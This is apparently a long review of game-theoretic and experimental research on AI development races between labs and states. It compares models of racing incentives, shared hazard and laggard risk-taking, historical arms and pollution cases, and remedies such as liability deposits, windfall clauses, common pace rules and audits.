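Suppose that all the labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. The hazard falls by only V/N, because the other labs are as dangerous as before. Waiting costs the lab r. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize, which was 1/N, by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected profits, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. So the lab accepts the delay if

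V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. If a common rule delayed every lab by a month, the hazard would fall by all of V, no lab's chance of the prize would change, and the hurdle would then be just r.

Two terms raise the racing hurdle. The contest adds κ(N − 1)π. The second term, (N − 1)r, is added because one lab's delay protects all N labs, but the lab counts only its own protection. Gan calls this the hazard externality. It includes all the harm that a lab's speed does to its rivals, even if that lab goes on to win, so it is broader than the moral-hazard effect, which concerns precautions that help when a rival wins.

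### Three labs in a hurry

The main example has three labs, with r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at a half, which makes the prize worth three times B. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize 55 per cent of the time, so the contest is far from winner-takes-all.

Even so, a month's delay lowers the chance of winning the prize by 1.7 percentage points for a lab that is level in the race, which reduces its expected profits by 2.5 per cent. Discounting for the wait adds 0.25 per cent, bringing the loss to 2.75 per cent. Because the lab counts only a third of V, it will wait only if V reaches 8.25 per cent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Of those 8.25 points, discounting accounts for 0.25, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

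| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule's 0.06 per cent does not halt progress completely, because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months each lab has nearly 3,000 times as much as it started with. Most of the benefit still depends on waiting for years. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the lowest risk it would set is 47 per cent.

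These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the size of the prize. Gan set κ by assuming that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, calculating that V is 8.3 per cent at that pace, and choosing the value that would make labs stop there. Discounting and the hazard externality came to only 0.75 per cent, so the contest had to account for the other 7.5.

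So the contest outweighs the hurdle because of how the example was set up. The calculation does show how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that fast when speed is that dangerous. If κ were half as large and everything else stayed the same, they would slow down until the risk was 49 per cent.

### Two forces that multiply each other

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Awarding the prize by lottery would remove the contest and lower the chance from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap. The hazard externality would account for the remaining 6 points.

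Now suppose that each lab first has to count all the hazard it creates for the others, while the contest continues. The chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 27 points of the gap. In this order, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. Gan averages the shares from the two orders to get 65 per cent.

The order matters because the forces multiply. The racing hurdle can also take the form

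N·[r + κ(N − 1)π/N]

where the part in brackets is what a lab gains by arriving a month sooner. The contest raises that gain from 0.25 to 2.75 per cent, or 11 times. The hazard externality then multiplies the result by 3, which puts the racing hurdle at 33 times the common rule's. Labs spend half their computing power on capability only when both forces are at work. Taking away either one removes much of the same danger, which is why the two separate reductions, of 63 and 42 points, add up to more than the whole gap.

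If every lab published all its findings immediately, both forces in this model would disappear. The White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, would leave both in place.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives a similar split. With no information, an enmity of 0.9, a decisiveness of 10 and equal shares of the risk, the chance of disaster is 51 per cent. Removing the contest first eliminates all of it. Removing the moral-hazard effect first, by counting only the winner's safety level, lowers the chance to 11 per cent, so 22 per cent of the original risk is due to the contest. The contest's average share across the two orders is 61 per cent. This is close to 65 per cent only by coincidence, and at a decisiveness of 5 the average is 51 per cent.

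The balance between the hazard externality and the contest for the prize also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent and again assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, V at that pace is 1.7 per cent, and a much weaker contest is enough to explain the race. That contest multiplies the gain from speed by about 2.3, compared with 3 for the hazard externality, and accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average.

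If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, the contest isn't needed to explain that pace, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs beyond it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10 per cent. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the threshold, since they allow for the possibility that no full-speed race happens, and the danger given such a race should be higher.

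All these figures count only harm to the labs. If a catastrophe would harm the public nine times as much as the three labs together, a lab that had to bear all the harm, to the public and the labs, would weigh ten times V, instead of a third of it, against its 2.75 per cent gain from a month's speed. It would accept a delay once V reached 0.275 per cent, almost exactly where labs stop under the common rule, even though competition for the prize was unchanged. So the pull of the prize looks larger than the hazard externality partly because the comparison leaves out most of the people a catastrophe would hurt.

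### When only the leader creates danger

The hazard externality multiplies the gain from speed because each lab creates only a fraction of the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the more advanced of two firms creates danger, so the moral-hazard effect can't arise.

In this model, the danger ends once both firms have stopped for good, and a firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never passes the point where a further step would no longer be worthwhile for a firm even if its rival were not advancing. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and stop too.

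The ceiling can still be very high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a market according to how advanced their technologies are. With values from one of the paper's graphs, a firm that is level with its rival increases its profits at a rate of 0.3 by improving its product and at a further 0.5 by taking the rival's customers. The rate of danger starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances.

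If the firms split the market equally regardless of what they built, the paper's formulas imply that both would stop when the danger reached 0.3, after running a 22 per cent risk of disaster. Two firms that decided jointly would stop at the same point. When they compete for customers, they may continue until the danger reaches 0.8, with a total risk of 78 per cent, and no equilibrium has a risk below 44 per cent. The whole increase comes from the pull of the prize. A firm that pushes the technology forward creates all of the added danger itself, not half of it, so no externality multiplies its gain from speed.

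If news travels with a delay, but fast enough that the firms always stop eventually, each firm would like to stop second. The firms then overshoot the ceiling, but by less when the average delay is shorter.

Mistrust can be worse. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each prefer to stop at once if the other did too, but each suspects that its rival is a reckless type that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever.

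Better transparency doesn't always help at moderate levels of trust. When firms can find out sooner whether a rival has stopped, each loses less by waiting for proof, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only if they can find out sooner still. Disaster can therefore be certain even though neither the prize nor shared responsibility would be enough to keep two trusting firms racing.

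The leader is also the only source of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Firms can race, or they can keep pace with the steadily rising level of safe capability and run no risk. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant rate below 0.5, the firms race, and both are better off than if they had kept pace with safety. If that rate is above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is.

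Between 0.5 and 1, both outcomes are possible, and firms may go on racing when both would prefer not to. The width of this range is proportional to how much each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. If it didn't reduce them at all, the range would disappear, so here too rivalry explains all of the racing that both firms would regret.

### More competitors

Economists who model AI races disagree about whether races with more labs are more dangerous. In the main version of Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five, because each extra lab is another rival to beat and leads each lab to take a smaller fraction of the hazard into account.

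In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds the opposite in the weakest-link model described earlier, where the most reckless player's preferences determine everyone's restrictions. A single developer would be safest, but two competitors are worse than three or more, as long as no player values the prize more than it fears a catastrophe.

The table compares these results. The middle column comes from a variant of Gan's model in which each lab's contribution to the hazard stays the same when others join. The last column uses a two-player numerical example from Polborn. In that example, the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and a player whose technology is 10 per cent stronger than its rival's has about 17 times the rival's odds of winning.

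| Competitors | Racing hurdle, hazard divided among the labs (% a month) | Racing hurdle, fixed hazard per lab (% a month) | Chance of catastrophe under the weakest-link rule, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 42% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 39% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 35% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 32% |

The columns differ in whether each lab's own contribution to the danger shrinks as the number of labs grows. When labs divide a fixed hazard among them, each lab's contribution shrinks, so a lab that speeds up has less and less to fear from its own work. With a fixed hazard per lab, the contribution stays the same, and beyond three labs each one races slightly less hard because its expected share of the prize is smaller. The total danger still rises in Gan's examples because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

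Under the weakest-link rule, a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's creates all of the extra danger, however many rivals it has. A catastrophe also harms it almost as much in a large field as in a small one; as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". But the player is less likely to gain from the risk when it has more rivals, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

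A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a conclusion closer to Gan's. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises what the authors call "conditional doom risk".

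The conclusion depends on whose safety determines that risk. In the paper's abstract, each firm trades off spending on safety against its chance of reaching AGI first, and Fudenberg and Koh describe the model as Armstrong and colleagues' game with market structure added. An account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, refers to a single firm that "brings about doom". These descriptions suggest that the risk depends on the safety of the firm that reaches AGI first, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though none is explicit.

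If that is right, it would explain why Polborn's two papers disagree. In a field of ten equal firms, each wins only a tenth of the time, so when only the winner's safety counts, most of the danger a firm's carelessness might create never arises. Its reward for speed shrinks less. If each firm's chance of being first is proportional to its speed, a firm that goes 1 per cent faster raises its chance by about 0.5 per cent of its former value against one equal rival, and by about 0.9 per cent against nine. A larger field would then make racing more dangerous even if the losers added no danger themselves.

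Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional doom risk reverses at that size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, firms in a small field may use extra resources to improve safety as well as capability.

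Dziuda explains that firms race towards something with a negative expected value because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize and remain exposed to everyone else's carelessness. Dropping out would protect it only if enough of its rivals slowed down in response.

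## Evidence on shared responsibility and on competitors who fall behind

The percentages in the race models follow from assumptions about how competitors behave. The moral-hazard effect requires them to take less care when others share the benefit, and the selection effect requires the loser to be the more careless one. Neither effect matters unless a competitor that doesn't win can still cause serious harm. There is some evidence on all three assumptions, but most of it comes from outside AI.

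### Sulphur and nitrogen over Europe

Emery-Xu and colleagues use air pollution as an example of states doing less when others share the benefit. Detailed figures appear in a working paper from 1994 by Murdoch and Sandler, in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, which compares sulphur and nitrogen oxide emissions in 26 European countries. Nitrogen oxides usually travel further than sulphur, so a country that cuts them keeps less of the benefit. The averages, counts and totals in this table come from adding up the paper's country figures:

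| | Sulphur | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a country's emissions that landed at home | 25% | 4% |
| Average share that landed anywhere in the 26 countries | 51% | 19% |
| Countries that emitted less in 1990 than in 1980 | 21 | 13 |
| Change in total emissions, 1980 to 1990 | −7.9 million tons | +0.7 million tons |
| Share of emissions from vehicles in 1980 | 4% | 54% |

The sulphur cut was 29 per cent of 1980 emissions. Total nitrogen oxide emissions rose because an increase of about 1.1 million tons in the Soviet Union outweighed the net reduction elsewhere. This pattern is consistent with the moral-hazard effect, since a country kept about a quarter of the benefit of a sulphur cut but only a twenty-fifth for a nitrogen cut.

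Another possible explanation is the source of the emissions, shown in the last row of the table. Nearly half of all sulphur came from power plants, which governments could control directly. More than half of the nitrogen oxides came from cars and lorries, so reducing them meant changing what millions of drivers bought. Murdoch and Sandler say this is probably why their model, which treats each country as a single decision-maker, works poorly for nitrogen. They add that scientists were less certain about the damage from nitrogen.

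The treaties also differed. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its members to cut sulphur by 30 per cent from 1980 levels, while the Sofia Protocol of 1988 required only that nitrogen oxide emissions return to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. But the treaties can't explain the whole difference, because about half of the decade's sulphur cut had happened by 1985.

Sandler (1998), in *Global and regional public goods*, names several factors that help countries act together, including a high share of the benefits for the country that acts, scientific certainty, a small number of essential participants and an influential leader.

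Comparing countries that emit the same pollutant avoids some of these problems. France kept 33 per cent of its own sulphur, while Denmark kept only 12 per cent. Murdoch and Sandler tested whether countries that kept more of their emissions also cut them more, after allowing for income, political freedom and other differences. In their preferred model for sulphur they did, but the relationship was only marginally significant. They found no reliable relationship for nitrogen oxides. In a version of the study with 25 countries (Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent 1997), the model again worked well for sulphur and less well for nitrogen.

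The 1994 study found much stronger evidence that countries relied on their neighbours. For each ton of sulphur that other countries' cuts kept off its territory, a country voluntarily cut almost four tons less of its own emissions. A typical country had to cut about four tons to keep one ton off its own soil, so this was nearly complete free riding. Competitors in the race model also take less care, but they don't rely on a careful rival to make up for it.

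European nitrogen emissions have fallen by 50 per cent since the 1990s and sulphur dioxide emissions by 80 per cent, according to the Finnish Environment Institute, Syke. ERTICO's *Significant fall in European emissions since 1960 revealed* attributes part of the slower progress on nitrogen oxides to the growth of transport. The share of each pollutant that lands in the country that emitted it hardly changes from year to year, so it can't explain why countries that made so little progress on nitrogen in the 1980s later made much more.

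There is also no prize in pollution control, so a government that pays to clean up its power plants doesn't help a neighbour win anything. The emissions data therefore modestly support the idea that states do less when they keep less of the benefit, but they don't show how strong that effect is during a race.

### When a laggard gambles

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a competitor that is behind chooses once and then depends on luck. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), such a competitor can wait until it understands the technology better.

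Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster, which harms both states equally. At level 3 the technology is safe.

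Suppose that the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and that the laggard expects the leader to win safely if it waits. Each time the laggard deploys its basic version, the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending, either in victory for the laggard or in disaster. If enmity is 0.3, the laggard gains 0.3 by turning a defeat into a victory and loses 0.7 by turning a defeat into a disaster. Deploying is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster each time is below 15 per cent. If enmity is 0.6, the limit rises to 30 per cent.

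This calculation leaves out the leader's own risks and the chance of catching up, but its result is close to the full model's. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and the same 50 per cent chance, Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard always deploys if the risk is below about 17 per cent. Above that level, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits.

The limit in the simple calculation is enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt ends the race. Stafford and colleagues prove that the same product determines, under certain conditions, whether a close race is safer than an unequal one:

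- If the product is low, neither state deploys anything until it reaches level 3, and there is no risk.
- If it is moderate, the laggard waits. The race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up, because it then starts to deploy.
- If it is high, the laggard gambles. The race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then deploy the same basic version with a better understanding of it.

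A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and only slightly behind. One that is far behind has so little chance of winning that it gives up. The leader may also take more risks when it faces a dangerous laggard, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that rivals who know they are equal are the most dangerous, whereas Stafford and colleagues find that equality can make rivals safer. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about competitors who are behind. In the single-choice model, a competitor with low capability can be as careful as any other if it accepts a lower chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state which is behind also understands its technology less well, so even its weakest version is risky. Their result would not apply to an AI company that understood its systems as well as the leader did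 and was behind only because it had fewer chips.

The result also holds in an extension where each state's accidents harm only itself. The leader then has no reason to prevent the laggard's disaster, but a hostile and capable laggard still gambles. Researchers can therefore look for such gambles in an experiment where nobody's accident hurts anyone else.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies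 split the prize.

Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, which took away everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent cap therefore had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

A small risk was tempting even under the highest cap. Against a rival who chose Safe in all nine rounds, one Unsafe choice won the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of then losing it. In the race model's terms, decisiveness was infinite, because the smallest lead was enough to win.

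The main analysis covers 338 participants' choices from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time under the 10 per cent cap and 56 per cent under both the 60 and 90 per cent caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, but the data supported neither. They predicted that people would be more careful under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10 per cent cap after people behaved differently from what their original model predicted.

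They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was just significant (p = 0.048) in a model that included each participant's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) without it. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, participants were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In simpler models that combine all these situations, participants who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

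Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations and don't show that one round's choice caused the next. They also cite earlier experiments on contests, in which people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning. Together, these results make it plausible that people gamble when they fall behind, but the new experiment adds more evidence that people become careless when their competitors are.

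### Why the winners were less careful

Winners in the experiment chose Unsafe more often than losers did. The rules guaranteed this, because both companies started level and only an Unsafe choice could put one ahead.

This complicates the selection effect, in which the loser is more careless because it is less capable. When competitors are equally capable, the more careless one is more likely to win. Suppose the winner chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine and the loser in three, under a cap of 90 per cent. The risk would be 60 per cent if only the winner's choices counted, but 45 per cent if both companies' choices counted equally and neither changed its behaviour. The selection effect therefore occurs only if the leader is far enough ahead in capability to win while taking more care. The experiment can't show whether the leading AI laboratories have such an advantage over their closest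 rivals, because it gave everyone the same capability.

### How to test for moral hazard

The experiment doesn't test the moral-hazard effect either. An unsafe winner risked only its own earnings, and a loser's choices endangered nobody. Participants couldn't protect a rival's victory, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would neglect to do so.

A test would need a shared disaster, so researchers could keep the same race but have any disaster wipe out both companies' earnings. Its probability would be the cap multiplied by a weighted average of how often each company had chosen Unsafe. Only the winner's choices would count for one group of pairs (γ = 1), while both companies' choices would count equally for another (γ = 0.5). Two companies that chose Unsafe equally often would face the same risk under either weighting, so any difference between the groups in how often people chose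 Unsafe would come from how responsibility was shared. If the moral-hazard effect is real, people should choose Unsafe more often when the weights are equal.

The researchers would have to compare how careful companies choose to be, rather than how many disasters occur. Because a careless company is more likely to win when both start level, equal weights could lead to fewer disasters even while making everyone less careful.

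They could also vary enmity by paying the loser something after a safe race. The effect should shrink as this payment rises and vanish if the loser receives as much as the winner. To study unequal harm separately, they could add a group in which a disaster takes all of the loser's earnings but only half of the winner's.

Such a study would not have to be very large. In the 2026 experiment, behaviour under the 10 per cent cap differed from that under the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. By the usual statistical rule, a study needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. This study would need more, because members of a pair influence each other.

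### Can a competitor that doesn't win cause a disaster?

The Cold War provides good evidence that either competitor in a race can cause a disaster that harms both. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and that American and Soviet early-warning systems both falsely reported nuclear attacks, bringing the world close to nuclear war many times. A false alarm in either country could have led to a war that devastated both, regardless of which had the better missiles.

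Some of this danger comes from ordinary work. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study of American high-containment laboratories that found about one accidental infection with a dangerous pathogen for every 100 person-years of full-time work. At that rate, a laboratory with 50 full-time staff would average about one infection every two years. Its place in a race would change that rate only if it affected how carefully the staff worked.

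These examples count against setting γ at 1, but they don't support the weighted sum either. If the Soviet system had mistakenly triggered a war, a perfect American system would not have halved the damage. False alarms and laboratory leaks are closer to independent risks, and if the model treats them that way, counting the loser's safety level can make competitors more careful instead of less.

AI systems can also be stolen. Criminals have stolen cyberweapons from the US government and used them. Stafford and colleagues point out that a thief who steals a cyberweapon's code already has the weapon, while a physical weapon would still have to be built from the stolen design. A laboratory in second place could cause a disaster if it had a dangerous system and security too poor to prevent its theft. However, the stolen American cyberweapons came from one of the most capable developers in the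 world, so the thefts are better evidence that powerful systems are dangerous than that losing developers are.

An accident at an AI laboratory that later lost the race would show that γ was below 1 for that kind of harm, but even a complete list of accidents would not be enough to calculate its value. If one laboratory had six accidents and its rival had four, we could not conclude that γ was 0.6, because nobody would know yet which laboratory would win, and a single failure of the more powerful system might do more damage than all ten accidents. Accidents at several laboratories would also be evidence that the laboratories' risks were independent, and if they were, no single value of γ would describe the danger.

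### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases to illustrate how a laggard behaves. They arrange them by whether capabilities were private or public and by whether the gap with a capable leader was small or large:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
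| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The cases concern information and the gap between competitors, so they are not evidence about the loser's share of the risk.

In 1957, during the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.

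The missile gap shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but the United States, the supposed laggard, was really the leader. The main evidence of risk-taking is the number of missiles, not a reduction in precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves distinguish races to invent a weapon from races to build more of an existing one. In their model, a competitor that discovers it is far ahead can relax, yet the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

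The space race comes closer to the model. The United States had not treated speed as a priority before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then revived its delayed Vanguard project. It put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958, a month after a failed launch. A public demonstration by a close rival evidently made the laggard hurry. But the failed launch harmed no other country, so there was no shared disaster to weigh against speed. The race to launch the first satellite was also already over, and the United States carried on because it expected further contests.

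South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy prevented a race, because South Africa's rivals didn't know how far behind they were. That is plausible, but it is hard to see why they class the case as one with a small gap between competitors. The two superpowers were far ahead of South Africa and, by this account, its rivals were far behind. Since no race took place, the case can't show how a laggard behaves in one.

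Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons have not tried to catch up with those that have them. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build them but held back. In the model, laggards give up because they know the gap is too wide. The treaty gave countries other reasons to hold back, since its members receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and a country that tries to build a bomb risks retaliation. North Korea is an exception, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity. Stafford and colleagues also expect hostile laggards to gamble, but only if they have a reasonable chance of success.

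A fifth case, the atomic bomb, doesn't fit the idea that laggards take the greatest risks. The American team carried out its first nuclear test in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg for the view that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. They also report that scientists on the project and in the Soviet biological weapons programme said they put performance before safety because a rival might catch up.

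## Remedies

A remedy has to change what a competitor gains or gives up by taking care. Some remedies make causing a disaster worse for the competitor responsible, or make losing the race less bad. Others slow every competitor at once, change what competitors know and share, or change how much they must sacrifice for safety.

### Making the party that causes harm pay

Suppose a winner whose technology causes a disaster must pay 0.1, where a safe win is worth 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a μ of 1.44, no luck and no information about capabilities, the formula for unequal harm gives a safety level of 0.89, up from 0.80. If the money goes to the loser, safety rises slightly more, to 0.90, because each team has less to fear from a rival's accidents and so less need to win. A payment of 0.25 is enough for complete safety, whoever receives it.

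These figures assume that only the winner's safety counts. If the loser can cause a disaster too, the rule has to reach the loser. Think of γ again as the chance that the winner, rather than the loser, runs the one critical test, and let whoever runs a failed test pay L. The equilibrium condition is then

η·s − (2γ − 1)·(1 − s)·L = c·[1 − η·(1 − γ) + L]

where c is 0.72, as before. With equal shares, the payment needed for complete safety rises from 0.25 to 0.70. If the rule exempts the loser, it rises to 1.40, because a competitor then escapes payment in half the cases where its own carelessness causes the disaster.

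Tan calculates how large such a payment would have to be in a race where two states decide when to deploy an AI. In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, the AI works 80 per cent of the time, and a disaster costs each state 20. Each state wants to deploy first once the prize is worth 12.5, but the two states together benefit only if it is worth 22.5. A liability of 40 on the state that deploys an unsafe AI raises the first threshold to 22.5. The liability has to be twice one state's loss because the deploying state would suffer its own loss of 20 whoever deployed, so that loss doesn't deter it.

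This threshold comes from the May 2026 revision of *The Suicide Region*. The original draft (Tan, 2025) gave a formula that falls to zero when the winner takes the whole prize, which would mean that no liability is needed where the race is fiercest.

Nobody can pay for a catastrophe, and one that killed everyone would leave nobody to collect. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money in advance with an independent custodian and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without a safety certificate, whether or not the AI does any harm. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but points out that smaller deposits would still make states wait for a larger prize. In the example, a deposit of 10 raises the prize threshold from 12.5 to 15.

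That calculation assumes the developer pays only if its AI is unsafe, so it matches the proposal only if the certifier can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Tan also argues that the deposit would deter developers from risking extinction as well as smaller disasters, because they can't know in advance which kind an unsafe AI would cause. But Tan acknowledges that a state that expects defeat to end its independence may be willing to give up the deposit to win.

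Liability is more promising for disasters that the winner would survive with much of its prize intact. In the earlier example, where the winner escapes 0.2 of the harm, making it pay that 0.2 would lower the chance of disaster from 46 to 20 per cent. This requires a court that can collect the money, so it could work for companies in one country but generally not for rival states.

### Making defeat less costly

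*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. The aim was to spread the benefits of AI, but Bova and colleagues found that such a promise could also make a race safer. If the winner gives away much of the prize, a competitor loses less by coming second.

Let τ (tau) be the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and let w measure how a competitor feels about the donation. When w is 0, it values donated money as much as its own, and when w is 1, it considers the donation worthless. The clause multiplies enmity by

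(1 − τ) / (1 − w·τ)

Suppose w is 0.4, so a competitor values each donated dollar at 60 cents. In the no-information race with an enmity of 0.9, a pledge of about 30 per cent lowers enmity to 0.72, which is low enough for complete safety. Each competitor's expected payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.56, because avoiding disasters is worth more to it than the money it pledges.

The clause also weakens the moral-hazard effect, because a competitor that gains more from its rival's safe victory has more reason to make that victory safe. But with equal shares of the risk, complete safety requires a pledge of about 54 per cent.

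Bova and colleagues find that a leader often has reason to keep the clause even after it knows it is ahead. When capabilities are public and the leader's advantage is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 without the clause. A pledge of 62.5 per cent would let it choose complete safety and still win, raising its payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader far enough ahead to choose complete safety without the clause would gain nothing from it.

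This depends on competitors caring about where the donations go. When w is 1, the formula leaves enmity unchanged however much the winner donates. Tan avoids this problem by giving part of the prize directly to the loser. In the example above, a guaranteed share of 22 per cent has the same effect as a liability of 40, and the required share approaches a half as the disaster gets worse. But if the prize is military dominance, the winner can't easily give away part of it.

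The promise must also be believable. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so that no company gives up anything alone. This solves the problem of getting companies to join, but collecting on the promise remains a problem because a company that wins a race for transformative AI may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### Slowing every competitor at once

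A common rule deals with the loser's share of the risk directly, because it binds competitors before anyone knows who will lose. Gan compares such a rule with restraint by one of the three racing laboratories in the earlier example. The table shows how far the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe falls when either one laboratory or all three cut their capability research:

| Share of computing power spent on capability | One laboratory cuts | All three cut |
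|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

Even a laboratory that almost stops its capability research achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its two rivals slow down from 50 to 35 per cent but remain dangerous. An 18-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe would still be worth having, but the laboratory gives up most of its chance of the prize to achieve it. Gan also finds that if the prize is less valuable than the example assumes, rivals may respond to a small cut by speeding up.

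In this model, all three laboratories would break a voluntary promise to keep to the common rule's pace, because at that pace another month of delay reduces the danger too little to be worthwhile for a laboratory that is free to choose.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't require such a promise. It commits the companies to four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

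The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies spend more on safety. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It doesn't fall further because the laboratories respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking the computing power from their customers. The same increase in safety spending under a common rule would bring the chance down to about 4 per cent. Gan doesn't model the quality of the audits, so good ones could reduce the danger more than this.

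Competitors might enforce a rule themselves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which careful developers can slow a careless one, for example by refusing to collaborate with it, but lose some speed themselves. If carelessness makes a developer 50 per cent faster and the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. A penalty severe enough to halt careless developers can make care prevail throughout this range, even if imposing it also halts the careful ones.

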